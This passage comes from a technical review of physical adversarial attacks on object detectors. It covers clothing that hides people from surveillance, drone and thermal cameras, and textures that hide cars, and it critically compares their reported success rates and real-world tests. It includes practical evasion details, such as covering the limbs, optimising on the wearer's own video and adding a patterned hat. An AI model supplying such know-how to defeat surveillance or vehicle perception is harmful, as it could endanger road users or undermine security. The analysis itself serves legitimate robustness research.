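where $x$ is the picture rendered with pose $\theta$, camera $\eta$, lighting $\lambda$ and background $b$, and $i^*$ is the box that best fits the person. Li and colleagues call this expectation over pose transformation. It is ordinary EoT with the body pose added to the list of things that vary. Each of the 300 rounds uses 100 new combinations, with cameras all around the person and up to 30 degrees above the horizontal.

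The variable $z$ is the random noise from which Stable Diffusion generates the pattern. UV-Attack keeps the prompt, such as "horse", fixed and searches for noise that produces an effective pattern, whereas the vehicle attack CNCA adjusted the features that represent the prompt. UV-Attack first compares many noise candidates without gradients, then uses gradients to refine the best one. It repeats the pattern over the clothes and warps it with thin-plate splines.

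Li and colleagues also turned off classifier-free guidance, a standard setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. With guidance, the patterns looked more natural but fooled the detector less well.

### UV-Attack's results

The main test used 1,000 random poses and five people from ZJU-MoCap, a collection of motion recordings. Li and colleagues optimised AdvCaT's pattern on the same kind of body model in a fixed pose, and also tried their own diffusion method in a fixed pose. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent against Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. (The paper uses both names for its detector.)

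| Texture | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 1.50 | 6.75 | 10.05 | 17.90 |
| AdvCaT | 24.40 | 25.50 | 25.60 | 28.50 |
| Diffusion, fixed pose | 24.50 | 25.40 | 25.45 | 25.50 |
| UV-Attack, poses from a video | 82.50 | 82.50 | 84.30 | 85.60 |
| UV-Attack, sampled poses | 85.65 | 85.80 | 86.65 | 92.75 |

The paper's main comparison, 92.7% against 28.5%, comes from the last column. In the fixed-pose row, the diffusion model does no better than AdvCaT, so it contributes almost nothing here. Most of the gain comes from varying the pose. Drawing poses from the mixture model instead of a video adds only about 3 points at an IoU threshold of 0.1. The mixture model also has an advantage in this test, because the test poses are drawn from it.

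When the pose was fixed in both optimisation and testing, AdvCaT scored 97.20% and UV-Attack 98.36% at an IoU threshold of 0.1. The two patterns were about equally strong on a motionless person, but AdvCaT's lost nearly three quarters of its effect when the pose varied.

Li and colleagues' 49.5% against YOLOv8 also comes from tests with a fixed pose. They optimised the texture against Fast R-CNN and tested it on YOLOv8 without further changes, at an IoU threshold of 0.1. AdvCaT scored 25.25% in the same test. The diffusion patterns therefore transfer better, but the tests didn't measure how well the clothes hide a moving person from YOLOv8.

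For the physical tests, the team filmed five people, fitted a body model to each and printed the textures on long-sleeved tops and trousers. The paper's introduction gives an ASR of 85% for people moving freely, compared with 25% for AdvCaT, but the results section has no matching experiment and describes no test of printed AdvCaT clothes. The physical results it does describe are:

- 82% against Fast R-CNN, with both thresholds at 0.5
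- 84%, 83% and 80% in one-minute videos from a hallway, a lawn and a library
- 92% to 98% in six other scenes, with 100 frames from each and the camera 1 to 5 metres away

The 85% is at least in line with these figures. The 25% is close to AdvCaT's simulated results, so it shouldn't count as evidence about real cloth.

Covering the limbs made the texture much more effective in simulation. A texture on the upper body alone had an ASR of 23% against the R-CNN detector. Adding the arms raised this to 47%, and adding the thighs as well raised it to 84%. When the team optimised a texture for one person and tested it on another, the success rate fell by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in body shape and movement. An attacker would therefore get the best results with a short video of the person who will wear the clothes.

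### Optimising a whole walk

UV-Attack treats every pose as a separate picture, but a surveillance camera records a person for many consecutive frames, and one clear detection may be enough to raise an alarm. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, from November 2025, describes a shirt, trousers and a hat that researchers in Guangzhou and Beijing optimised together over a complete walk.

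A neural network first maps photographs of shop-bought clothes onto the flat texture of each garment. The method keeps each garment's six colours printable by converting them to printer inks and back, and blends only the converted colours. The optimisation then moves up to 600 control points per colour.

The simulated person walks at about 1 metre per second. The researchers set nine key poses and filled in 12 frames between each pair, which gives a repeating cycle of 109 frames. HOOD, a neural cloth simulator, calculates how the shirt and trousers hang and fold in each frame. Its settings range from light, soft fabric to stiff, heavy fabric, and it pins the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body so the clothes don't slide off.

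The loss gives more weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident:

$$L_{\text{seq}}=\sum_t w_t L(x_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L(x_k)}}$$

where $L(x_t)$ is the detector's confidence in frame $t$ and $\gamma$ is 2. If three frames have confidences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their weights are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The loss is then 0.67, compared with 0.37 for a plain average, so the optimisation works mainly on the third frame.

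To test the printed clothes, the researchers recorded 24 videos indoors and 24 outdoors, each about three seconds long, from 12 directions around the wearer. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres high and pointed steeply down. They repeated the recordings for three simpler versions of the clothes. The table shows the average percentage of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer and the percentage of videos in which it never detected the wearer. The paper doesn't give separate results for indoors and outdoors.

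| Version | Frames, simulated | Frames, filmed | Whole videos, simulated | Whole videos, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7 | 86.2 | 73.6 | 39.6 |
| Without the hat's texture | 70.9 | 61.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| Without the sequence loss | 86.1 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 4.2 |
| Without cloth simulation | 58.3 | 56.6 | 13.9 | 2.1 |

The filmed results for whole videos correspond to 19, 6, 2 and 1 out of 48. As intended, the sequence loss raised the share of missed frames, by 15 points, and the number of fully hidden walks, from 2 to 19. The hat probably matters so much because a camera pointed steeply down records a lot of the head.

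The detector found the wearer in 14% of frames overall, but these detections clustered in certain videos. In 19 of the 48 videos, it missed the wearer in all 180 frames, which would almost never happen if detections were spread randomly, so it must have found the wearer in about 23% of frames in the other 29. The clothes may therefore work well from some directions and fail fairly often from others. All the simulated sequences show someone walking forwards, so they provide little evidence about how the clothes perform when the wearer crouches or raises their arms.

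AdvSerial also has a sequence loss, which penalises a detection more heavily when it interrupts a run of missed frames. In simplified form, the weight of frame $t$ in a sequence of $T$ frames is

$$w_t=\alpha^{T-t}(1+\lambda n_t)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of frames in a row that the detector has just missed, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. With both set to 1, a single detection at the end of an eight-frame sequence gives a loss of 8/36, or 0.22, but one at the start gives only 1/29, or 0.03. Both leave a run of seven missed frames, so the loss isn't a pure measure of how long the person stays hidden. Adding this loss alone to a simpler version of AdvSerial raised its simulated ASR by only 2.7 points, from 82.8% to 85.4%. That ASR counts individual frames, however, and could miss some of the benefit.

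### Clothing for drone cameras

Yan and colleagues designed VFACamou to hide people from drones. Like UV-Attack, it combines UV-Volume with a diffusion model. It also varies the person's size in the picture to imitate a drone at different heights. A pretrained network estimates the strength, direction and colour of the light in each background photograph, and the renderer lights the person to match. VFACamou also uses a military-colour penalty, with weights that depend on where the person will wear the clothes.

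The detection loss is unusual:

$$L_{\text{det}}=\max_i\big[\mathrm{IoU}_i\cdot\mathbb I(c_i>\tau)\cdot\mathbb I(\text{class}_i=\text{person})\big]$$

Each $\mathbb I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The loss is the overlap between the true box and the best "person" box whose confidence $c_i$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. As written, the loss has a gradient for the box's position but none for its confidence, so one would expect it to misplace boxes rather than remove them. Yet VFACamou's ASR against Faster R-CNN was about 93% at every IoU threshold from 0.01 to 0.5, which means the boxes did disappear. The published formula may leave out part of what the code does.

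In the same simulated test, at an IoU threshold of 0.1, UV-Attack had an ASR of 43.28% and AdvCaT 3.64%. UV-Attack scored 85.80% at that threshold in its developers' own test, so such figures depend heavily on the set-up. Much of VFACamou's lead comes from varying the person's size, as its ASR without that step was 58.96%. Against YOLOv8, with textures optimised for that detector, the lead was smaller, at 66.86% to 58.36%.

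In the physical test, one person wore a printed long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers outdoors while a drone filmed from changing angles and distances. Yan and colleagues chart the results for five detectors and conclude that the clothes remain effective. However, the optimisation didn't cover views from overhead, because the simulated cameras were only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 30 metres away is about 9 metres higher than the person.

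Yan and colleagues write in their abstract that VFACamou reduces "human detection rates". This could mean detection by people, whom they name as a target in the introduction, or detection of people by software. Either way, their camouflage score measures only colour, not whether people can spot the wearer. *SeamCam* (2026) offers a better-tested alternative for images of camouflaged animals. It measures how well software can locate the animal from the available visual evidence, and it agreed with the judgements of 94 people much better than earlier measures did. But it relies on a detector's proposals, so an adversarial texture might get a good score by fooling the software while remaining obvious to people.

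### Clothing for paired visible and thermal cameras

Some detectors combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, so a printed pattern alone may not be enough to evade them. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a shirt and trousers made of 25 mm squares. Each square is either printed fabric, which lets body heat show, or thin aluminium film, which changes how it appears on the thermal camera.

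The two materials must not overlap because the film would interfere with the print. An earlier design laid special transparent films over printed fabric, but these cut the light passing through by 30% and made the pattern fainter. Ordinary aluminium film is cheaper, but it would hide the print completely. The new design therefore treats each square as a choice:

$$X_i=p_i\,[r_i,g_i,b_i,t_{\text{body}}]+(1-p_i)\,[r_f,g_f,b_f,t_{\text{film}}]$$

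Here $p_i$ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The optimisation can adjust the fabric's red, green and blue values, but the film's colour and both thermal values are measured and stay fixed.

The print colour of a square has no effect if film covers it, which makes the optimisation awkward. At each step, the method picks about 70% of the squares at random, fixes their material and adjusts their colours. For the rest, it fixes the colours and adjusts $p_i$ as a continuous number. In simulation, this gave ASRs of 98.8% to 100% on five detectors. The straight-through estimate, which AdvTiles uses, gave 86.8% to 96.8%, and AdvCaT's Gumbel-softmax method gave 22.6% to 87.8%.

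The researchers then filmed five volunteers at distances of 2 to 15 metres, from all directions and at different times of day. They took one pair of images per second from 116 videos, 5,220 pairs in all. The first three detectors in the table combine the two cameras' data at different stages, while the last two each use one camera. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Clothing | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Visible only | Thermal only |
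|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Random squares | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Optimised | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

Random squares did no better than ordinary clothes, so the effect comes from the optimisation. The last two columns overstate how well the clothes would work against a system that runs both single-camera detectors and raises an alarm if either finds a person. The wearer would have to evade both at once, which could have happened in anywhere from 26% to 61% of the image pairs.

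The simulation used AdvCaT's 3D models of people and clothes, and the paper doesn't describe varying the pose. The clothes therefore address the problem of a second camera more than the problem of a moving body. A chequered suit with aluminium squares would also be conspicuous. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a T-shirt that looks plain black until built-in heaters activate colour-changing dyes and reveal the pattern.

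### A pose, a frame or a whole video

These studies all report success rates, but the rates measure different things. Both results in the table are percentages, and a dash means that the study gives no single figure.

| Clothing | What counts as one trial | Confidence threshold | IoU threshold | Simulated | Filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UV-Attack | An image of one pose, or a frame | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.8 | 82 |
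| Sequence-level | A frame, averaged by video | 0.3 | 0.1 | 94.7 | 86.2 |
| Sequence-level | A whole video | 0.3 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 39.6 |
| VFACamou | An image of one pose, or a frame | 0.5 | 0.1 | 93.0 | – |
| Visible-thermal | A pair of images | 0.6 | 0.5 | 99.6 | 71.0 |

The sequence-level clothes have the highest result in filmed tests, even though their thresholds are the hardest for an attacker to meet. But their wearers only walked, while UV-Attack's wearers moved more freely.

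A high average success rate can hide weak performance in the most important pose, as well as frequent detections. AdvSerial's wearers evaded the detector about 81% of the time on average over the six movements, but only 64% of the time when they walked. UV-Attack's best one-minute video has about 1,800 frames, so its 84% success rate means that the detector found the wearer in nearly 300 of them.

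Many systems pass detections to a tracker, which follows each person from frame to frame and can bridge short gaps. Huang and colleagues tested AdvSerial clothing against trackers at a simulated road junction. The clothing increased the longest gap in tracking by DeepSORT, which depends on a detector, from 10 frames to 74. The longest gap for SiamRPN++, which compares each frame with an earlier picture of the person and needs no detector after the start, grew only from 6 frames to 8.

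## Physical tests and the gap between simulation and reality

Printed textures usually do worse than simulated ones. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt evaded YOLOv2 in 74% of frames in digital tests, but in only 64% in physical tests indoors and 47% outdoors. UV-Attack's success rate dropped from 93% in simulation to 82% on real clothes. This loss, called the simulation-to-real gap, can arise at any point between the image file and the detector. The printer shifts the colours, the material reflects light, the printed pieces don't quite fit the surface, distance removes detail, and the camera's processing changes the image further. Most studies report only the total loss.

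### Paper dolls

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause with what they called paper dolls. They printed 20 photographs from COCO, laid separately printed adversarial patches over objects in them, photographed the results and ran YOLOv2 on the new pictures.

They considered three explanations for the loss. The camera and file compression might subtly change the pattern. Pasting a patch digitally might leave artefacts along its edges that help the attack. Or a large printed poster might differ from the digital original in colour or texture.

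The dolls worked only slightly better than the large posters that people had held up. Since the small printouts reproduced the patches very closely, Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss comes from the imaging process, meaning the camera's post-processing, the reduction to pixels, and compression.

Large-format printing, an unsteady hand and the light at 15 different places affected the posters but not the dolls, so they can probably explain only the small difference between the two. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the camera from that of the patch's edges. A patch on a doll has a real cut edge, so any helpful artefacts of digital pasting disappear in the same step that introduces the camera. Wu and colleagues don't report a test that keeps the digital edge, such as pasting the patch digitally, printing the finished picture and photographing the print. They also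 judged the printouts faithful without reporting colour measurements, so ink may account for part of the loss they attribute to the camera.

The dolls provide little evidence about clothing. Wu and colleagues crumpled some of the patches, but paper creases differently from cloth, and even results from flat posters may not hold for shirts. FCOS, a detector that estimates how close each pixel is to the centre of an object, was the easiest to fool with posters but fairly resistant to shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a poster hides the middle of the body, whereas a patterned shirt looks more like the clothes in the training pictures. Hiding the middle can't be the whole explanation, because unoptimised posters did not fool FCOS.

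### Colour, surface and fit

Researchers rarely measure the effect of ink alone. Xu and colleagues' colour formula, for example, combines the effects of the ink, the fabric and the phone's camera. In the Voronoi camouflage study, changing a single colour removed much of the pattern's effect, which suggests that colour errors can matter a lot.

The effect of shine is also hard to isolate. FCA's texture lost most of its effect on simulated metallic paint, but researchers usually test vehicle textures on paper or stickers. Li, Tan and colleagues, citing limited money and time, printed FPA and four rival textures on an ordinary colour printer and stuck them to a model car. They didn't compare matt and glossy prints of the same texture.

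A projected texture does not have to be printed or fitted to an object. The projector test by Fang and colleagues therefore shows whether an edited picture still works on a real surface and through a real camera, but not whether anyone could reproduce it in paint.

The best evidence on fit comes from PAV-Camou. Liu and colleagues optimised the texture against Faster R-CNN, stuck prints of it to a 1:20 model of a Chevrolet Impala on a turntable and ran six detectors on the video. The table shows the percentage of frames in which three of them detected the car. The last two rows each give results with one part of the method left out.

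| Surface | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.8 | 62.5 | 84.1 |
| Random pattern | 81.8 | 44.3 | 95.5 |
| PAV-Camou | 9.1 | 1.1 | 70.5 |
| Without the adjusted UV map | 45.5 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Without the combined renderers | 50.0 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe the distortions from the unadjusted map as hard to see with the naked eye. Yet YOLOv3 detected the car with that print more often than it detected the plain car. Each row probably comes from a single print that someone stuck on by hand, though, so a careless application could look like a flaw in the method.

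The size of the gap also depends on the detector. In simulation, the same texture had an attack success rate of 89.8% against Faster R-CNN and 87.2% against SSD. On the model car, it was just as effective against Faster R-CNN as in simulation but had little effect on SSD.

Differences in fit can also distort comparisons between attacks, because a texture's rank then reflects the wrapping as well as the optimisation. Liu and colleagues had no suitable flat map for the rival 3D textures, so they printed rendered pictures of the car and cut out the patterned parts. Zhou and colleagues pasted FCA's and RAUCA's textures on piece by piece, but enlarged and repeated the square patterns of DTA and ACTIVE to cover the whole car.

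### Distance and scale

Distance affects both the texture and the detector. In simulation, Liang and colleagues found that the AP for their gradient-calibrated texture rose from 1.2 (out of 100) at 5 metres to 3.9 at 15 metres, so the attack became a little weaker. On a 1:24 model car, AP fell with distance instead. They think this was because the detector itself weakened at longer range and the uncovered tyres became harder to make out. A low AP at long range is therefore evidence that the texture is effective only if the detector can still find a plain car at that distance.

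Most physical tests of vehicle textures use model cars. With the same lens, a 1:24 car at 50 cm looks as large as a full-size car at 12 metres. But a sticker misplaced by 1 mm on the model corresponds to an error of 2.4 cm on the real car, so tests on models may exaggerate problems with fit. These tests also leave out haze, dirt and ordinary traffic, which could make the textures seem more effective than they are.

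Some published distances are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues tested 1:12 models of an Audi e-tron at reported distances of 5 and 10 cm, equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a real car. The models are about 40 cm long and would hardly fit in the picture at that range, so the units are probably wrong. The test was otherwise thorough, with 4,032 photographs of seven cars in sunlight, shadow and darkness.

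### How the main studies tested

The table lists the conditions of the main physical tests. The upper rows are clothes and the lower ones vehicles.

| Texture | Object | Distance and viewpoint | Place or light | Footage | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt | T-shirt | People walking | Indoors and outdoors | 24 videos in all | YOLOv2, Faster R-CNN |
| Invisibility Cloak | Pullovers | Two distances, front and back | Ten places | 40 photos per shirt | YOLOv2 and others |
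| AdvTexture | T-shirt, skirt, dress | 2 m, full turn | Indoors and outdoors | 192 frames per garment | YOLOv2 and others |
| AdvCaT | T-shirt and trousers | 3 m, full turn | Indoors and outdoors | 192 frames per outfit | Faster R-CNN |
| UV-Attack | Top and trousers | 1–5 m | Indoors and outdoors | 100 frames in each of six scenes | Fast R-CNN |
| Sequence-level clothes | Shirt, trousers, hat | Steeply from above, 12 directions | Indoors and outdoors | 48 videos | YOLOv3 |
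| Universal Physical Camouflage | Two full-size cars | 8–12 m, within 45° of a central view | Outdoors | 120 photos, 453 video frames | Faster R-CNN |
| ACTIVE | 1:10 model | Eight directions | Five places | 240 photos | YOLOv3, YOLOv7 |
| FPA | 1:24 model | Three distances, all around | Three places | 100 photos | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and others |
| PAV-Camou | 1:20 model | Full turn, from 0° and 20° above | Turntable | About 88 frames | Six detectors |
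| R-PGA | 1:24 model | 20–50 cm, from 30° and 60° above | Three light levels | About 1,200 photos | YOLOv3 |

Few tests have used full-size cars. Universal Physical Camouflage, from 2020, is the only paper in the table that did, and it used flat patterns on parts of the car. Liu and colleagues designed PAV-Camou for real vehicles but tested it only on the model car. The evidence for whole-car textures therefore comes from model cars and simulators. Clothing has been tested on people wearing it, usually a few metres from the camera.

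### R-PGA on a model car

Lou and colleagues compared six textures on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 in three kinds of light. The table shows YOLOv3's AP, from 0 to 1, in these tests and in their CARLA test. "Gradient reweighting" is the same group's other 2025 attack.

| Texture | Simulated | Model car, average | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.525 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
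| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 |
| Gradient reweighting | 0.152 | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.121 | 0.562 | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| RAUCA (end-to-end) | 0.112 | 0.345 | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

R-PGA was the strongest texture and DTA the weakest in both tests, but the order in between changed. ACTIVE was fifth of six in simulation and second on the model. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.66. (A second table in the paper assigns some of the simulated scores to different textures, but the order changes whichever table is right.)

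The raw scores in the first two columns aren't directly comparable, because views from directly overhead lowered even the plain car's simulated score. Dividing each score by the plain car's gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, ACTIVE was about as effective on the model as in simulation, with 36% of the plain car's AP on the model and 37% in simulation. From simulation to the model, the share rose from 23% to 62% for gradient calibration and from 4% to 31% for R-PGA.

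Light explains much of the change. In normal light, the AP scores for R-PGA, RAUCA, gradient calibration and ACTIVE were within 0.06 of one another. In low light, YOLOv3's AP for gradient calibration rose to 0.815, not far below the plain car's. Gradient calibration doesn't model light on the paint, and using CARLA's noon and night settings evidently wasn't enough to make it work in real strong and low light. RAUCA and ACTIVE, which both learn the effect of lighting from simulated pictures, remained much more effective.

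ACTIVE may also have benefited from the choice of car. The rival textures were mostly designed using a Toyota Camry or an Audi e-tron, whereas ACTIVE's repeating pattern is meant to fit any car. If Lou and colleagues used the published textures on the Q5, those with a UV map would have fitted less well.

R-PGA's average precision (AP) was 0.044 lower than that of its closest rival, ACTIVE. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 0.061 because they compare R-PGA with RAUCA, which they name as the best rival even though ACTIVE had a lower AP. They also photographed the model car only from 30 and 60 degrees above, whereas most textures are weakest when the camera is level with the car, roughly where another driver's camera would be.

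### One texture against several detectors

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, report a more moderate loss. This group, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, is not the one behind PAV-Camou. They optimised a single texture against four detectors at once, choosing detectors that call for different changes to the texture. They measured the similarity of two detectors $a$ and $b$ by the angle between their gradients:

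$$S(a,b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two detectors' gradients point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. For gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96. The selection starts with the least similar pair in a pool of detectors. It then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest similarity to any detector already chosen is the lowest.

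The gradients from such different detectors often conflict, and they may conflict on the doors but not on the roof. The attack therefore reconciles them separately in each block of 16 by 16 texture pixels. In simulation, this gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 76.8% against the four detectors, compared with 62.9% when the whole texture was treated as one block. The attack also blanks out random parts of the texture during optimisation, so that the effect can't depend on one small area that might be covered. Without this step, the ASR was 70.0%.

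Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the texture physically by printing it on matt film, which should reduce reflections, and putting it on a 1:18 model car. The attack success rate fell from 76.8% to 65.7% for the four detectors used in the optimisation, from 82.1% to 72.8% for convolutional detectors, and from 80.0% to 70.6% for transformer-based ones.

They attribute the drop mainly to small differences between the scenes in CARLA and the places where they photographed the model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by simulating the test site. The colours of the film, the joins between pieces and the camera could all have contributed. They also don't report the distances or the number of pictures for the physical test. In simulation, most of the attacks they compared were much weaker from the side, so a different mix of viewpoints could make the gap look larger or smaller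 than it is.

### The same patch in different scenes

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a digital copy of the test site. It reconstructs a real scene from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, adds an adversarial patch to the reconstruction and renders the scene from many positions. The patches are flat and cover about 20% of an object, so the results apply to full-surface textures only by analogy.

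To check the method, they stuck printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They then rendered the reconstruction from the same camera positions. For comparison, they also used a common shortcut, which warps a flat picture of the patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it into the image. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, against an image classifier.

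| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
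| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

The flat overlay's worst error was at close range and a steep angle, where it predicted a success rate of 60% for a patch that almost never worked. AdvScene was very accurate there, but beyond 3 metres it overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 points and was less accurate than the overlay.

Yuan and Zhang summarise the match as 99.3% "consistency", which is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates. This measure understates the error because overestimates in one group of pictures cancel underestimates in another. The flat overlay scores 93.5% on it despite its 60-point error.

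They then rendered patches in 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, with 2,457 viewpoints and camera settings per scene. For attacks meant to make an object disappear, they subtracted the detector's miss rate without the patch from its miss rate with the patch. If the detector misses a plain sign in 30% of views and the patched sign in 50%, the patch scores 20 percentage points.

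The patches usually succeeded most often near the view they were optimised for, and less often as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the effect was more uneven and often lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the sign can turn edge-on when the camera moves one way but not the other. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also failed in different parts of the same scene. An average from one or two test sites can therefore be a poor guide to results at another site. The driving results are less certain than the others, since the check with printed patches used a classifier instead of a detector and was least accurate at longer distances.

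Yuan and Zhang also varied the random transformations used to optimise the patch. Without any transformations, the patch had almost no effect away from its original view. Changes in perspective, rotation and scale produced most of the improvement, while blur, noise and compression alone produced almost none.

This finding need not contradict Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the camera causes most of the loss, because the two experiments measure different things. The paper dolls were flat pictures, so changes of viewpoint could have little effect. AdvScene's pictures are rendered, so preparing a patch for a real camera's processing could bring little benefit. For the same reason, AdvScene can't show how much the printability penalty helps once a patch is printed. The penalty made little difference there, which shows only that restricting a patch to printable colours does little to weaken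 it.

### From missed frames to a vehicle's behaviour

A texture that fools a detector on a real car may still not change how another vehicle drives. Self-driving software tracks detected objects over time, then plans a path and controls the vehicle, so it doesn't brake or steer based on a single image. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined three earlier attacks that hide objects such as stop signs and pedestrians. It combined four detectors with tracking, planning and control, and measured outcomes such as collisions instead of counting the frames in which a detector missed the object. It found limitations that keep these attacks from strongly affecting the whole system, and proposed a new attack, SysAdv, that takes the rest of the system into account.

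One reason missed frames may not matter is that a tracker can follow an object through short gaps in detection. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after ten missed frames in a row, and the detector misses a car in 80 frames out of 100, which is an ASR of 80%. If the detector finds the car in every fifth frame, the tracker never loses it, but if the 80 missed frames are consecutive, the tracker loses the car for most of them.

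The distance at which the detector misses the car matters just as much. A vehicle at 54 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop. If it detects a stationary car 40 metres ahead, it can begin to brake long before it is within 5 to 12 metres of the car, the range that R-PGA's model-car test represents. A texture that works only in that range might therefore cause no collision, while one that works from 40 metres down to 20 could cause one even if the detector finds the car in every later frame.

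Many vehicles also carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a printed colour pattern may have little effect on either. To show a danger on the road, a test would have to use a full-size car, begin the approach from beyond the braking distance, and record whether the vehicle stopped.

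## Effects on unfamiliar detectors and on detectors trained to resist

Most of the success rates so far come from tests on the same detector the attacker optimised against. Someone trying to avoid detection by a real camera usually doesn't know which detector it uses, and the operator may have trained that detector to resist attacks. Either can make a texture much less effective.

### Why some textures transfer and others don't

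Consider one small step of the optimisation. The attack changes the texture to lower its loss on detector A, following the gradient $g_A$. The loss on another detector, B, then changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the texture has two pixels, $g_A$ is (3, 4), $g_B$ is (4, −2) and the step size is 0.01. The loss falls by 0.25 on A but by only 0.04 on B. If $g_B$ were (4, −4), the same step would raise the loss on B by 0.04.

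Two detectors tend to have similar gradients if they rely on the same features. Those features depend largely on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts edges, textures and shapes from the image. Developers rarely train a backbone from scratch, and often start from a public network such as ResNet-50 before training the whole detector on COCO. Detectors with different designs can therefore share many of the features that a texture exploits, and may have learned what people look like from the same photographs.

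Hu and colleagues tested three AdvCaT patterns on six detectors in simulation. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.1.

| Pattern made for | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | DETR | YOLOv3 | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 99.36 | 92.22 | 65.11 | 36.05 | 28.21 | 18.05 |
| Deformable DETR | 71.73 | 43.99 | 88.77 | 48.19 | 23.26 | 16.38 |
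| YOLOv3 | 23.74 | 12.72 | 27.28 | 15.57 | 94.59 | 20.33 |
| Random pattern | 0.85 | 0.50 | 5.76 | 4.95 | 3.31 | 2.10 |

The Faster R-CNN pattern transferred poorly to YOLOv3, whichever of the paper's two figures is correct. The main text gives 23.26%, but the full table in the supplement gives 28.21%. The table lists 23.26% in the row below, so the figure in the main text probably comes from the wrong row.

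The 92.22% on Mask R-CNN is unsurprising because Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines each object. The rest of the table is consistent with the backbone affecting transfer. In their standard versions, the first four detectors use ResNet backbones, while the YOLO detectors use Darknet backbones. Transfer among the first four ranged from 36% to 92%, but transfer between them and the YOLO detectors was only 13% to 28%. The YOLOv3 pattern was slightly less effective against YOLOv2 than against Faster R-CNN, so patterns don't necessarily transfer well between detectors that share a name. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the backbone's effect.

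These results all come from digital tests, and Wu and colleagues' patterns transferred well in such tests but poorly when printed on shirts. Hu and colleagues suggest optimising against several detectors at once, as Liu, Wang and colleagues later did for their vehicle texture.

### Newer and larger detectors

Textures can still transfer to recent detectors, at least within the YOLO family. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes clothing patterns optimised only against YOLOv10b and tested on versions of YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. Compared with random patterns in the same colours, the optimised ones lowered AP by about 0.37 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.50 for a small version of YOLOv9 but only 0.18 for the largest. Size doesn't explain all the variation, since the smallest version of YOLOv12 lost only 0.27. The smallest versions already did worse on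 people in the random patterns, so their AP had less room to fall. Wang and colleagues also found that AdvTiles transferred fairly well from YOLOv8 to the 2026 detector YOLO26.

The results from Yan and colleagues are much less favourable to the attacker. In their simulated test, UV-Attack had an attack success rate of 62.18% on FCOS but only 5.08% on YOLOv9. AdvCaT scored 0.08% on YOLOv9, but it barely worked on Faster R-CNN in this test either, so its score is weak evidence about transfer. UV-Attack's result is more informative because its texture clearly worked on some detectors and not on others.

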